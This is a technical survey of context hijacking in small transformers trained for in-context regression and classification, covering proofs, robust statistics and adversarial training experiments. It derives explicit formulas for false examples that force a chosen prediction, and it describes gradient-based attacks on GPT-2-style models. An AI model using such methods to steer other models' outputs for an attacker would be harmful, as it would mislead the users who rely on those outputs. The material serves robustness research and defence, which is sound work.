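# Context hijacking in transformers trained for in-context regression and classification: what the theory shows

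## In-context regression, linear attention and the meanings of hijacking

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to infer a task from examples in its input, or prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, a language model given three English words with their French translations, and then a fourth English word, will usually supply the French. Most networks that do this are transformers, which take in a sequence of vectors and, layer by layer, update each vector with information from the others, an operation called attention. The examples in the prompt act like the training set of an ordinary learning algorithm, so anyone who can write or alter some of them can influence the answer. Context hijacking means steering a prediction by changing or adding examples while leaving the question itself the same.

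Nobody has a usable formula for what a large language model computes, so proofs about hijacking concern much smaller transformers trained from scratch only on regression or classification problems. Garg and colleagues began the study of such transformers in 2022. In the regression setting, the correct answer is a number, the attacker wants the model to predict a different number, and the simplest architecture's prediction can be written as a one-line formula.

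### Prompts made of numbers

A regression prompt has the form (x_1, y_1, ..., x_M, y_M, x_query). Each input x_i is a vector of d numbers, each label y_i is a single number, and each pair (x_i, y_i) is one example. Every label satisfies y_i = w·x_i, where w is a weight vector shared by all the examples and w·x_i is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The model is not given w and must predict w·x_query, the label of the final input, or query.

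During training, the researchers draw new inputs and a new w for every prompt, usually taking each coordinate of w from a standard normal distribution. Memorising answers therefore does not help, and the network can lower its error only by extracting w, or something nearly as good, from the examples. The number of examples in a training prompt, N, can differ from the number in a test prompt, M. For example, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) use d = 20 and N = 40 in their experiments in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*.

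The classification version keeps only the sign of w·x, so the label y = sign(w·x) is +1 on one side of the boundary w·x = 0 and −1 on the other. In *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025), w has length one and varies around a fixed average direction. Li, Zhang and colleagues chose this setup because language models often answer correctly with no examples. The average direction represents what the model has memorised, which the examples then adjust to the task.

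A transformer works on a matrix, so the prompt has to become one. The common format gives each example a column, with the input on top and the label underneath, and gives the query a column with a zero where its label would go:

```
E = [ x_1   x_2   ...   x_M   x_query ]
    [ y_1   y_2   ...   y_M      0    ]
```

This matrix has d + 1 rows and M + 1 columns. After the network has run, the number in the bottom-right corner is the prediction. (For the larger GPT-2-style transformers, Anwar and colleagues put x_i and y_i in separate columns instead.)

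### Attention without the softmax

For each column of E, a standard attention layer computes a score against every column. A function called the softmax turns those scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer adds to the column a mixture of all the columns in those proportions. Linear self-attention drops the softmax and uses the raw scores as the weights. One layer computes

f(E) = E + (1/M) · P E (Eᵀ Q E)

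where ᵀ marks a transpose, and P and Q are square matrices with d + 1 rows, the only quantities that training adjusts. Q sets the scores and P sets what each column contributes. Raw scores can be negative and have no upper limit, which will matter once somebody hostile is choosing the examples.

Most of P and Q ends up as zeros. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that training leaves nonzero entries only in the top-left d × d block of Q, call it A, and in the single bottom-right entry of P, call it p. The score of example i against the query is then x_iᵀ A x_query, and the example's contribution to the bottom row is p·y_i times that score. The query's own column contributes nothing, because its label slot holds a zero. Adding up the examples, and writing W for the product pA, gives the prediction

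ŷ = (1/M) Σ y_i x_iᵀ W x_query.

So each example contributes its label, weighted by how closely its input aligns with the query. The formula doesn't compare examples with each other or account for whether a label is plausible.

### One step of gradient descent

A modified step of gradient descent gives the same expression. A linear model with weights v has squared error L(v) = (1/2M) Σ (v·x_i − y_i)² on the examples. At v = 0 the gradient is −(1/M) Σ y_i x_i, so a single step of size η from there gives v = η · (1/M) Σ y_i x_i. If the matrix W replaces the number η, the prediction for the query, v·x_query, is exactly the formula above (W is symmetric, so the order of the factors doesn't matter). A matrix used this way is called a preconditioner. It allows longer steps in some directions than in others, which is necessary when the inputs are more spread out along some axes. Zhang and colleagues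 point out that if the inputs have covariance Λ, a plain step yields roughly x_queryᵀ Λ w instead of the correct x_queryᵀ w. A preconditioner close to Λ⁻¹ removes this distortion.

Three groups established in stages that a transformer can compute this and that a trained one does. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote down weights that make one linear self-attention layer equal to one gradient step. They then trained such a layer on ten-dimensional regression problems with ten examples each. Its loss matched that of a gradient step with a well-chosen step size, and the two linear models were almost perfectly aligned. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that weights implementing one preconditioned step are a global minimum of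 a single layer's training loss. This did not show that training finds that minimum, because the loss is not convex and gradient descent might stall elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues showed that training does find it under gradient flow (gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps), with unlimited training tasks and small starting weights of a particular balanced form.

The minimum also has an explicit W. For inputs with covariance Λ it is

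W = [ (1 + 1/N) Λ + (tr Λ / N) I ]⁻¹

where tr Λ is the sum of the diagonal entries of Λ and I is the identity matrix. For standard Gaussian inputs Λ = I, and this collapses to

W = (1 + (d + 1)/N)⁻¹ I = N/(N + d + 1) · I.

Ahn and colleagues arrive at the same matrix. Their definitions include a minus sign and they mask out the query column, but neither choice affects the prediction when there is only one layer.

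The factor in front of I is always below one. Let S be the average of x_i x_iᵀ over the examples in a training prompt, and suppose W = cI for a number c. The prediction is then c · x_queryᵀ S w. Averaged over random w and x_query, its squared error is c² times the expected trace of S², minus 2cd, plus d. If S were exactly the identity, c = 1 would give zero error. But S is an average over only N random inputs, and for Gaussian inputs the expected trace of S² is d(1 + (d + 1)/N), which is more than d. The error is therefore smallest at c = N/(N + d + 1), which shrinks the predictions towards zero to compensate for the noise in a short prompt.

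With d = 20 and N = 40, the factor is 40/61, about 0.66. The optimal one-layer model is not a very good learner in this setting. The labels have variance 20, and the error formula of Zhang and colleagues gives the model a mean squared error of about 6.9 on clean prompts of 40 examples. Ordinary least squares, which solves directly for the best-fitting w, would make no error, because the labels contain no noise and 20 independent examples determine w. Longer test prompts reduce the model's error, but it levels off at about 2.4 even with unlimited examples, because the shrinkage stays fixed at its training value.

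For example, when d = 2 and N = 27, W = 27/30 · I = 0.9 I. Suppose the hidden vector is w = (2, 1) and the test prompt holds two examples, x_1 = (1, 1) with label 3 and x_2 = (1, −1) with label 1. The query is (1, 2), whose true label is 4. The average of y_i x_i over the two examples is ((3, 3) + (1, −1))/2 = (2, 1), which equals w. Multiplying by W gives (1.8, 0.9), so the prediction is 1.8·1 + 0.9·2 = 3.6. It differs from the true label only because W shrinks the estimate by 10%.

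If the second example is instead x_2 = (2, 0), with its true label 4, both labels are still correct and least squares would still recover w = (2, 1). The one-step model computes (3, 3) + (8, 0) = (11, 3), which becomes (4.95, 1.35) after halving and shrinking, and its prediction rises to 7.65. The new pair of inputs is not spread evenly over the two axes, as the first pair was and as Gaussian inputs are on average. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that the trained layer still predicts well with noisy labels and unusual queries, given enough examples, but not with inputs whose distribution differs from the one in training.

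Ahn and colleagues show that L layers, with P and Q restricted to the pattern of zeros above, carry out L preconditioned gradient steps on the same squared error. Analyses of deeper models start from this result. It is less clear how well any of this describes the transformers in actual use. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings on linear attention to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

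### What the attacker may change

The term "hijacking" for attacks on in-context learning goes back to *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning* (Qiang, Zhou and Zhu, 2023), which inserted adversarial tokens into the examples in a prompt to make language models produce target outputs. *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gave the name "context hijacking" to a failure of fact retrieval in which changing the context changes the fact that a language model returns. A hijack in the strict sense succeeds only if the model gives the particular output that the attacker wanted, whereas a jailbreak succeeds if it gets past the model's safety training and produces any unsafe answer. The two overlap when the attacker's chosen output is unsafe.

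Theorists have since applied the vocabulary of hijacking, or the mathematics behind it, to four different attacks. A model that withstands one may fail badly against another.

Anwar and colleagues study arbitrary replacement, in which the attacker picks a target value y_bad and replaces one or more of the examples with anything at all. A feature attack alters the input x, a label attack alters the label y, and a joint attack alters both. There is no limit on the size of the change, and the attacker knows the model's weights and the query. In the formula for ŷ, replacing one example means replacing one term of the sum with a term of any size, so a single example is enough to force any prediction. Anwar and colleagues score attacks in two ways. Targeted attack error is the squared distance between the prediction and y_bad, so a low value means that the attacker succeeded. Ground-truth error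 is the squared distance between the prediction and the correct answer. Both errors are high when an attack moves the prediction far from the correct answer but not close to y_bad.

Li and colleagues require every label in the prompt to be correct. Their attacker looks for the input closest to the query that has the opposite label. This requires knowing the classification boundary, because they project the query onto it and then move the result very slightly across. For example, if w = (1, 0), the query (0.5, 2) has label +1. Its projection is (0, 2), and the point (−0.01, 2) lies just over the boundary, so its correct label is −1. The test prompt consists only of copies of this labeled example, followed by the query. Because there are only two labels, any wrong answer is the one the attacker wants, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same.

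*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studies an attack that leaves the original regression examples unchanged and appends a suffix of extra ones. Each extra example is first drawn from the same task. The attacker can then shift its input by a vector of length at most ε, without changing its label, to make the prediction as wrong as possible in either direction. Fu and colleagues impose this bound because they consider unlimited replacement unrealistic, since a real adversarial prompt can contain only tokens from a finite vocabulary. The bound is a loose approximation of that restriction, because the vectors for a vocabulary are scattered points, not a small ball around each original example. In the one-layer formula, shifting one input moves the prediction by at most ε · |y_i| · ‖W x_query‖ divided by the number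 of examples, so under this bound the attacker's power depends on the length of the suffix.

In the fourth attack, the attacker perturbs only the query and leaves the examples clean. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, analyses this for a classification problem in which the two classes form Gaussian clouds on opposite sides of the origin, and each new task rotates the pair at random. The attacker can move the query by at most ε√d, which is less than the distance from the origin to the centre of either cloud, so the shift can never cancel the signal completely. This is the classic adversarial example from image recognition, applied to in-context learning. The context stays intact, so this is not context hijacking, and Kumano separates it from the other three attacks for that reason.

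## One altered example can force any prediction

Theorem 4.1 of Anwar and colleagues makes the one-example attack on the linear transformer precise. It concerns a model trained by gradient flow on standard normal inputs, from the starting weights that Zhang and colleagues use. To reach the target y_bad, the attacker swaps any one of the M examples for a false pair (x_adv, y_adv). The result has two versions:

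- **Label version.** The input x_adv is a fresh draw from the same normal distribution as the honest inputs. With probability 1, some label y_adv makes the prediction exactly y_bad.
- **Feature version.** The attacker fixes any nonzero label y_adv. With probability 1, some input x_adv makes the prediction exactly y_bad.

Both hold throughout training. Either the input or the label of the false pair can therefore come from the same distribution as the unaltered examples.

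### The proof

Before any simplification, the prediction depends on more of P and Q than the block A and the entry p. Write r for the first d entries in the bottom row of P, and s for the first d entries in the bottom row of Q. Multiplying out the attention formula gives four terms:

```
ŷ = (1/M) [  rᵀ (Σ x_i x_iᵀ + x_query x_queryᵀ) A x_query
           + (r · Σ y_i x_i) (s · x_query)
           + p Σ y_i x_iᵀ A x_query
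           + p (Σ y_i²) (s · x_query)  ]
```

Only the third term remains, because r and s start at zero and training never changes them. Zhang and colleagues prove this by computing the gradient, and the reason is a symmetry. For every training prompt with hidden vector w, there is an equally likely prompt with the same inputs and hidden vector −w, in which every label has the opposite sign. While r and s are zero, the model's error also changes sign between the two prompts. The derivatives of the prediction with respect to r and s stay the same, since the first contains no labels and the second contains only their squares. The two prompts therefore give opposite gradients for r and s, which average to zero.

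With W = pA, what remains is the one-step formula, a sum with one term per example. The model has no record of the order of the examples, so it makes no difference which one the attacker replaces. Say it is the first, and write ŷ_rest for the part of the prediction that comes from the others:

ŷ_rest = (1/M) Σ_{i≥2} y_i x_iᵀ W x_query.

The prediction equals y_bad exactly when

y_adv · (x_advᵀ W x_query) = M (y_bad − ŷ_rest).

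Everything on the right is a number that the attacker can compute. In the label version x_adv is already given, so the attacker divides by the bracket on the left:

y_adv = M (y_bad − ŷ_rest) / (x_advᵀ W x_query).

In the feature version y_adv is given, and many inputs satisfy the equation, because only the component of x_adv along the vector W x_query matters. Anwar and colleagues choose the input that points exactly along that vector, which is also the shortest solution:

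x_adv = [ M (y_bad − ŷ_rest) / (y_adv ‖W x_query‖²) ] · W x_query.

In the two-example prompt from the previous section, W = 0.9 I, the query is (1, 2), and the clean prediction is 3.6. Suppose the attacker wants a prediction of −10 and may alter only the second example, x_2 = (1, −1) with label 1. The first example alone contributes 4.05, so the right-hand side is 2 · (−10 − 4.05) = −28.1. Since x_2ᵀ W x_query = −0.9, changing the label from 1 to about 31.2 produces −10. Keeping the label at 1 and changing the input to about (−6.24, −12.49) also produces −10.

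### Probability 1, and every moment of training

The proof fails only when it would require dividing by zero. This happens in the label version if x_adv is exactly perpendicular to W x_query, and in both versions if W x_query is zero. If W is not the zero matrix, a normally distributed vector has zero probability of meeting either condition. The guarantee does not limit the size of y_adv, and an input nearly perpendicular to W x_query requires a very large label.

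The claim therefore holds at "every moment" only if W is never zero, which Zhang and colleagues prove in two steps. First, the size of A (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) stays equal to p throughout training, so if one reaches zero, the other does too. Second, p cannot reach zero if the scale σ of the starting weights is small enough. At p = 0 the model would predict zero for every query, which gives a higher loss than the starting weights do, and gradient flow never raises the loss. With d = 20 and N = 40, the condition is σ < 0.54. Theorem 4.1 does not include this condition, but its proof uses a lemma that requires it.

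The theorem thus applies even to the untrained model, whose predictions are close to useless. Training makes the attack easier. If A starts as a multiple of the identity, W rises steadily during training from less than 0.066 I to 0.656 I, so a given shift in the prediction requires a false example more than ten times as large before training as after it. The attack fails only if W = 0, and then the model's predictions don't depend on its examples.

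Gradient flow is an idealisation, so Anwar and colleagues also trained one-layer linear transformers by ordinary stochastic gradient descent and attacked them with the two formulas. The targets ranged from near the true answer to the prediction of an unrelated weight vector. Averaged over 1,000 prompts and three training runs, the targeted attack error was near zero across this range.

### How large the false example must be

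With d = 20 and 40 examples in both training and test prompts, W is about 0.656 I, and the standard deviation of the labels and the length of a typical input are both √20, or about 4.47. To move the prediction by one standard deviation of the labels, the attacker must make the product y_adv · (x_adv · x_query) exceed the original example's product by 40 · 4.47 / 0.656, or about 273. The product for an unaltered example is typically about 20 in size.

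In a label attack, the dot product of the original input with the query is random, with mean zero and standard deviation 4.47. An example whose dot product is one standard deviation from zero needs a label change of 273/4.47 = 61, or almost 14 standard deviations of the labels. Half of all examples need a change of more than 90 because their dot products are even closer to zero.

In a feature attack on an example with label 4.47, the new input must have a dot product of about 61 with the query. An input pointing straight along the query achieves this with length 61/4.47 = 13.6, roughly three times the usual length. (Allowing for the contribution of the original example changes these figures by less than a tenth.)

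Feature attacks need smaller changes than label attacks because of the input's dimension. An unaltered input of length 4.47 has a component of only about 1 along the query's direction, since its length is spread over 20 dimensions. Rotating the input to point along the query multiplies its influence by about √20 without changing its length. A label attacker cannot do this and can only change the label's size. In general, with N examples in training and testing, shifting the prediction by one standard deviation takes a label change of (N + d + 1)/√d standard deviations, or an input (N + d + 1)/d times the usual length.

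The attacker in the theorem can alter any example, and a sensible attacker would choose a favourable one. Among 40 examples, the best-aligned input typically has a dot product about 2.4 standard deviations from zero, which cuts the label change needed to about 26. The largest label is typically also about 2.4 standard deviations from zero, and with that label an input of length 5.7 is enough. About one honest input in 28 is at least that long. A filter that rejects strange labels would catch the label attack, but a filter on input length would usually have to reject honest examples to catch the input attack.

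### What the attacker must know

For standard normal inputs, an attacker can work out the weights, since W depends only on d and N. If the attacker uses the wrong multiple of the identity, c′ instead of the true c, the model predicts (c/c′) · y_bad. With the sizes above, guessing c′ = 1 would produce 0.656 times the target.

An attacker who can run the model does not need to know its weights or the other examples. For a fixed x_adv, the prediction is a straight-line function of y_adv, so the attacker can find the line from two runs with different labels and then calculate the label that produces the target prediction.

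Ignorance of the query is a greater obstacle, because both formulas contain x_query. Without it the attacker cannot force a particular number, but can still decide which rule the model applies. The model's estimate of the weight vector is W · (1/M) Σ y_i x_i, and one false pair can contribute any vector to that sum. To make the model use a weight vector w_bad of the attacker's choosing, it is enough that

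y_adv x_adv = M W⁻¹ w_bad − Σ_{i≥2} y_i x_i.

The model then predicts the label of every query as if w_bad were the true weight vector. This is more control than Theorem 4.1 describes, and it requires a larger change to the example. For an unrelated w_bad of typical length and a label of 4.47, the false input has to be about 18 times the usual length.

### When the alteration has a size limit

Unlimited size is the assumption on which the result depends most. Suppose that every input has length at most R and every label is at most B in absolute value, for false examples as well as honest ones. Each example then contributes at most B · R · ‖W x_query‖ / M to the prediction. Replacing one removes one such term and adds another, so

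|change in ŷ| ≤ 2 B R ‖W x_query‖ / M.

If the limits and weights are fixed, a single example's influence is proportional to 1/M, and an attacker who must stay within the limits cannot reach every target.

This gives a short prompt little protection. Suppose an altered example has a false label two standard deviations from zero (8.94) and an input of length 5.6 that points along the query. One in 20 unaltered inputs is longer than that. The altered example adds 8.94 · 5.6 · 4.47 / 61, or about 3.7, to the prediction, which is more than the model's typical error on clean prompts, about 2.6. The dimension is again the reason. An aligned example of ordinary size shifts the prediction by an amount of order d/M, measured in standard deviations of the labels, and d/M is not small here (20/40).

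If the same model receives 400 examples, the contribution falls to 0.37. An attacker who controls ten of the 400 can bring the total back to 3.7, so a longer prompt does not help against someone who controls a fixed share of the examples.

### Least squares has part of the same defect

Anwar and colleagues trace the weakness to the learning algorithm, because one gradient step has no means of identifying and removing outliers. They add that ordinary least squares has a similar problem, since its predictions are also linear in the labels. Its prediction is Σ h_i y_i, with weights

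h_i = x_iᵀ (Σ x_j x_jᵀ)⁻¹ x_query.

Changing one label by δ moves the least-squares prediction by h_i δ. Since h_i is nonzero with probability 1, one label can again force any answer. Least squares is more fragile here than the linear transformer. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, h_i has a typical size of 0.16, so moving the prediction by one standard deviation takes a label change of about 28, compared with 61 for the linear transformer.

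The comparison comes out differently for feature attacks, because the damage to least squares is bounded when all the labels stay the same. The zero weight vector has a total squared error of Σ y_i², and the least-squares solution cannot do worse. Least squares therefore cannot return a solution very far from the true w, because the error on the 39 clean examples alone would exceed that total. With the sizes used here, one altered input can push the prediction to at most roughly 15 above or below half the true answer. The one-layer transformer has no such bound, because it computes its estimate without measuring how well that estimate fits the examples.

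When Anwar and colleagues attacked least squares numerically, altering a single label worked much less well than altering a single input. The label that would hit the target exists, as the algebra shows, but the search stopped before reaching it. They allowed 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. If the steps are plain gradient descent on the squared distance to the target, a weight of 0.16 closes only about 40% of the gap in that time.

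### Robust regression

Statisticians have long studied regression with some false data. *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart, 2018) considers an adversary who inspects the sample and then changes a fraction ε of the labeled examples in any way. The attacker in Theorem 4.1 is a case of this with ε = 1/M, or 2.5% for 40 examples.

Classical robust methods look for the examples that don't fit and leave them out. *Robust Linear Regression Analysis* (2014) lists several, among them least trimmed squares, which fits only the subset of examples with the smallest errors. Least trimmed squares defeats the attack of Theorem 4.1. One can run least squares 40 times, omitting a different example each time. Because the labels contain no noise, the remaining 39 examples fit perfectly when the false pair is omitted, and they give the exact w.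 Omitting any other example leaves some error, unless the false pair agrees with w, in which case it does no harm.

The difficulty is that the number of subsets grows very fast. There are 91,390 ways to leave out four examples from 40, and around 10⁵⁵ ways to leave out 40 from 400. According to Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart, the efficient estimators known until recently could tolerate only a negligible fraction of outliers in high dimensions. Anwar and colleagues, citing Diakonikolas and Kane's 2023 book *Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, say that most of the progress on efficient robust regression came in the last decade.

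False labels are easier to handle than false inputs, because the inputs remain correct and a false label tends to produce a large error. A false input can be harder to detect. If it is very long, least squares fits it closely, since a small change in the weights removes most of a very large error. With the sizes above, an input ten times the usual length has an error after fitting that is less than a hundredth of its disagreement with the true w. The unaltered examples then have the larger errors, so a method that discards the worst-fitting examples may discard those instead.

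One remedy is to make gradient descent robust. At the current estimate v, each example has the gradient (v · x_i − y_i) x_i. Ordinary gradient descent averages these gradients, while robust gradient descent uses an estimate of their mean that outliers cannot move far. At v = 0 the gradients are −y_i x_i, the same vectors, apart from the sign, that the one-layer transformer averages. The transformer is therefore vulnerable because it takes a plain average where a robust algorithm would use a robust estimate of the mean.

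Even this can fail if the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Adil, Błasiok and colleagues (2026) explain why in *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples*. Let κ be the ratio between the largest and smallest variance of the inputs over all directions, and scale the inputs so that the largest is 1. The robust mean has an error of about √ε times the distance between v and w. The true gradient can be smaller than that distance by a factor of κ, so the error may exceed the gradient unless √ε · κ is small. For one false example in 40, and ignoring constants, this allows κ up to about 6. A better analysis requires only that ε · κ be small, which would allow κ up to about 40.

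Rescaling the inputs so that every direction has the same variance would remove the problem, but the algorithm would have to estimate their covariance from the same corrupted inputs. The efficient methods that do this use on the order of d² examples. Adil and colleagues give a fast algorithm that needs a number of examples proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors, but it requires ε · κ to be small. They also give evidence, from an analysis restricted to tests based on low-degree polynomials, that without such a condition an efficient algorithm may need many more examples to do much better than always guessing zero. *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression* (Klivans, Kothari and Meka, 2018) instead uses a family of convex optimisation problems called sum-of-squares. Its guarantee assumes bounded labels and inputs without heavy tails, and the number of examples required is polynomial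 in d⁴ or a higher power of d.

A transformer trained on a single input distribution avoids the covariance problem, because training on clean prompts has already put an approximation of Λ⁻¹ into W. Standard normal inputs are the easiest case, with κ = 1. But even when the covariance is known to be the identity, the efficient method that Adil and colleagues list needs on the order of d/ε² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 20 and ε = 1/40, d/ε² is 32,000, so the guarantee does not cover a prompt of 40 examples.

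## Attacks on GPT-2-style models, and training against them

A transformer with softmax attention and several layers can compute much more than one gradient step, so in principle it could learn to spot a false example and ignore it. In *Adversarial Robustness of In-Context Learning in Transformers for Linear Regression*, first published in 2024, Anwar and colleagues tested whether GPT-2-style transformers do this.

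### The models and the attack

Their standard model has eight layers and 6.4 million parameters. They train it for 500,000 steps on batches of 64 prompts, with 40 examples per prompt and inputs that grow from 5 to 20 dimensions early in training. Unlike the one-layer model, which predicts only the query's label, a GPT-2-style model also predicts the label of each earlier input from the examples before it, and its training loss averages the error over all these predictions.

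The training setup comes from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg et al., 2022), whose transformer almost matched least squares on clean prompts. Its mean squared error, scaled so that always answering zero gives 1, was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. The one-layer linear transformer has an error of about 0.34 on the same scale with 40 examples.

The GPT-2 architecture also rules out a literal copy of Theorem 4.1. Before each layer, and again before the final output, it rescales every column's vector to a standard length, an operation called layer normalisation. The prediction is a fixed linear function of the last rescaled vector, so the trained weights put a ceiling on its size whatever the prompt contains. No attacker can force a prediction above that ceiling. The experiments ask about targets of ordinary size, which they set by the formula

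y_bad = (1 − α) w·x_query + α w_⊥·x_query

where w_⊥ is a vector perpendicular to the true w. At α = 0 the target is the correct answer, and at α = 1 it is the answer that an unrelated weight vector would give. If w_⊥ has the same typical length as w, the mean squared distance between the target and the truth is 40α². A model that answers every query correctly despite the attack therefore has a targeted attack error of about 40 at α = 1, but only 0.4 at α = 0.1, where a low error is weak evidence that the attack worked.

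Anwar and colleagues' main attack on these models uses gradient descent to find the false examples. It picks k of the 40 examples at random, sets the inputs or labels under attack to zero, and then adjusts them over 100 steps to reduce the squared distance between the prediction and y_bad. Computing the gradient requires access to the model's weights. The step size is 1 for inputs and 100 for labels, the values that worked best within 100 steps. Adding momentum made no difference. Each result is an average over three models trained from different random seeds, with 1,000 prompts per model.

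### One input is usually enough, one label is not

At α = 1, altering a single input brought the eight-layer model's targeted attack error close to zero. Altering a single label was generally not enough, so the attacker had to change several. Joint attacks behaved like feature attacks but did slightly better, most visibly when k = 1. The pattern was the same at α = 0.5 and α = 0.1.

One false label of the right size was always enough to hijack the linear transformer. GPT-2-style models are harder to attack this way, plausibly because of layer normalisation. In their prompt format each label has its own column, and a very large label dominates that column's vector. After rescaling, labels of 1,000 and 10,000 give nearly the same result, so a single label's effect on the prediction levels off. By contrast, an input has 20 coordinates, so the attacker can still choose its direction after rescaling.

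Gradient descent may also have missed a suitable label, as it did when Anwar and colleagues attacked least squares. Because a label is one number, running the model on a fine grid of values would show whether a suitable label exists for any given prompt. They did not report such a search.

An example's position may also matter. The linear transformer treats examples the same regardless of position, but these GPT-2-style models add a learned vector for each position in the prompt. *Impact of Positional Encoding* analyses a single-layer transformer on in-context regression and finds that trainable position vectors widen the gap between training error and test error, and that attacks magnify this effect. Anwar and colleagues did not train a version without position vectors, so nobody knows how much these vectors contribute to their models' weakness.

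They did vary the number of examples. A longer prompt made the attack less effective when the number of altered examples was fixed, but robustness stayed about the same at every length when the proportion was fixed. The linear formula gives the same pattern when the false examples have a size limit. In the GPT-2-style classifiers of Li and colleagues, accuracy falls as the context grows, because the attacker supplies every example. Adding layers, which a later section covers, did not consistently improve robustness to the regression attacks.

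### How robust a model could be

The models fail even though the prompt still contains enough information to determine w. Suppose the attacker replaces k of the M examples. The true w still fits the other M − k exactly, because the labels contain no noise. Any weight vector that fits at least M − k examples must fit at least M − 2k of the unaltered ones, and 20 unaltered examples are enough to determine w. So when M = 40 and k is at most 10, w is the only vector that fits that many examples.

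Finding the true w also takes little computation at this size. A program can draw 20 examples at random, solve for the weight vector that fits them, and count how many of the 40 examples agree with it. With seven altered examples, about one draw in 240 contains none of them, and the weight vector from such a draw fits all 33 unaltered examples. A computer can solve a few hundred small linear systems quickly, so a learner could have no error under a seven-example attack.

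### Training on attacked prompts

Adversarial training is meant to move the transformer in this direction by training it on attacked prompts. For each training prompt, Anwar and colleagues draw an unrelated weight vector, use its answer to the query as y_bad, and attack the current model with five gradient steps on k randomly chosen examples, where k is 1 or 3. The model then trains on the altered prompt with the ordinary loss, so it has to give the correct answers despite the false examples.

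Adversarial pretraining uses attacked prompts from the start, for 5·10⁵ steps, while adversarial fine-tuning adds 10⁵ adversarial steps to a model that has already had 5·10⁵ ordinary ones. Both gave nearly the same robustness, but fine-tuning takes much less computation. An attack step takes about as much computation as a training step, so each adversarial training step takes roughly as much as six ordinary ones. Pretraining is therefore equivalent to about 3 million ordinary steps, and fine-tuning to 1.1 million including the initial ordinary training, or 0.6 million if the model already exists.

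Models improved most against the kind of attack they had trained on. The gain was particularly large for feature attacks. For label attacks, training on three altered labels per prompt helped more than training on one.

Training against one type of attack also gave some protection against the others. Training on feature attacks gave substantial robustness to joint attacks, which is unsurprising because 20 of the 21 numbers that a joint attack changes are input coordinates. It gave only modest robustness to label attacks. Training on label attacks gave modest robustness to both feature and joint attacks.

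A defender rarely knows how many examples an attacker will control, so it matters that the benefit extended beyond the number used in training. Models that had trained on three altered examples often withstood attacks on seven, especially if the training attacks had changed inputs. Even training on one altered input improved robustness to feature and joint attacks on seven.

A high targeted attack error is useful only if the model still answers correctly. A model that always answered zero would have a targeted attack error of about 20 at α = 1 without using its examples. Anwar and colleagues therefore also compared accuracy on clean prompts. Training against feature or joint attacks reduced it very little, while training against label attacks reduced it moderately.

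Adversarial training does little harm to performance on clean data, perhaps partly because the training loss averages over predictions at every position. A later example cannot influence an earlier prediction, so every prediction before the first altered example still trains the model on clean data. With one altered example in a random position, that covers about half of the predictions. Training against false labels does more harm, perhaps because they are harder to recognise. A false input is often unusually long or points in an odd direction relative to the query, but a false label looks wrong only when the other examples contradict it. With few examples to compare, a model that has learned to discount surprising labels may discount correct ones too.

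### Whether a stronger attacker would succeed

To save time, Anwar and colleagues trained the models against attacks of only five gradient steps. They tested them against stronger attacks, which took 100 steps and aimed at targets drawn in a different way. The robustness still held, so the models had learned to resist more than the exact altered prompts they saw in training.

But the training and test attacks use the same method. Both start from zero, follow the plain gradient and alter randomly chosen examples. Training against such an attack can leave a model vulnerable to inputs that the attack no longer finds. For example, if the prediction becomes almost flat around the starting point, gradient descent will barely move, even though a larger change to the same example would still produce y_bad. Researchers call this gradient masking. A fixed step size can also make the attack miss such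 inputs, because a step size that works well on an undefended model can be much too small or too large once training has changed how the model responds.

A more demanding test would let the attacker choose which examples to alter. To alter one example, the attacker could try all 40 and keep the best result. To alter three, the attacker could sample from the 9,880 possible sets, since attacking all of them on every prompt would take too much computation. Repeating the attack from several starting points and adding a search method that does not use gradients would show whether gradient masking affects the results.

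Averages over 1,000 prompts can also hide successful attacks. If an attack hit the target exactly on one prompt in ten and had no effect on the others, the mean targeted attack error at α = 1 would be about 36, compared with 40 for an attack that never worked. A defender would want to know how often the prediction lands near y_bad, which the mean does not determine.

If gradient descent reaches the target, the model is certainly vulnerable on that prompt, but a failed attack on an adversarially trained model shows only that this model resists attacks of this kind and length. Anwar and colleagues offer no theorem that limits what a better attacker could do to the trained models.

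### Attacks that transfer, and attacks that don't

The same altered prompts can also be used to test whether two models compute different functions. An attack transfers if the prompt that makes one model predict y_bad makes another model predict y_bad too. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, point out that if two networks compute the same function, an attack on the input has the same effect on both, even if they represent that input differently internally. A failed transfer therefore proves that two models compute different functions, but it does not show how widely they differ or whether they differ on ordinary prompts.

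Anwar and colleagues first tried the formulas from Theorem 4.1 on GPT-2-style models, replacing the first example in each prompt. The predictions became much less accurate but did not match the attack's target. This happened at every depth, and Anwar and colleagues concluded that these models do not carry out one step of gradient descent.

The conclusion is right, but accuracy on clean prompts is enough to reach it. The best possible one-step model has an error of 0.34 on Garg and colleagues' scale, hundreds of times the error of their transformer. The result also doesn't favour any particular alternative. The attack would also move a least-squares prediction without hitting the target. For a given alignment between an example's input and the query, least squares gives the example on average 61/40 times the weight that the linear transformer gives it. A false label calculated for the linear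 transformer therefore typically moves the least-squares prediction about one and a half times as far as the attacker intended.

### Between random seeds

The comparison between seeds is more informative, because the models have the same architecture, training recipe and accuracy on ordinary prompts. Anwar and colleagues used one model to make attacks on three inputs or seven labels, then measured the targeted attack error on another. The attacks transferred quite well among models with three or six layers, but transfer became steadily worse as model size increased. Attacks also transferred between small and medium models of different depths, but those made on the largest models transferred poorly to all others. Anwar and colleagues suggest that large transformers may learn different in-context algorithms when trained from different seeds.

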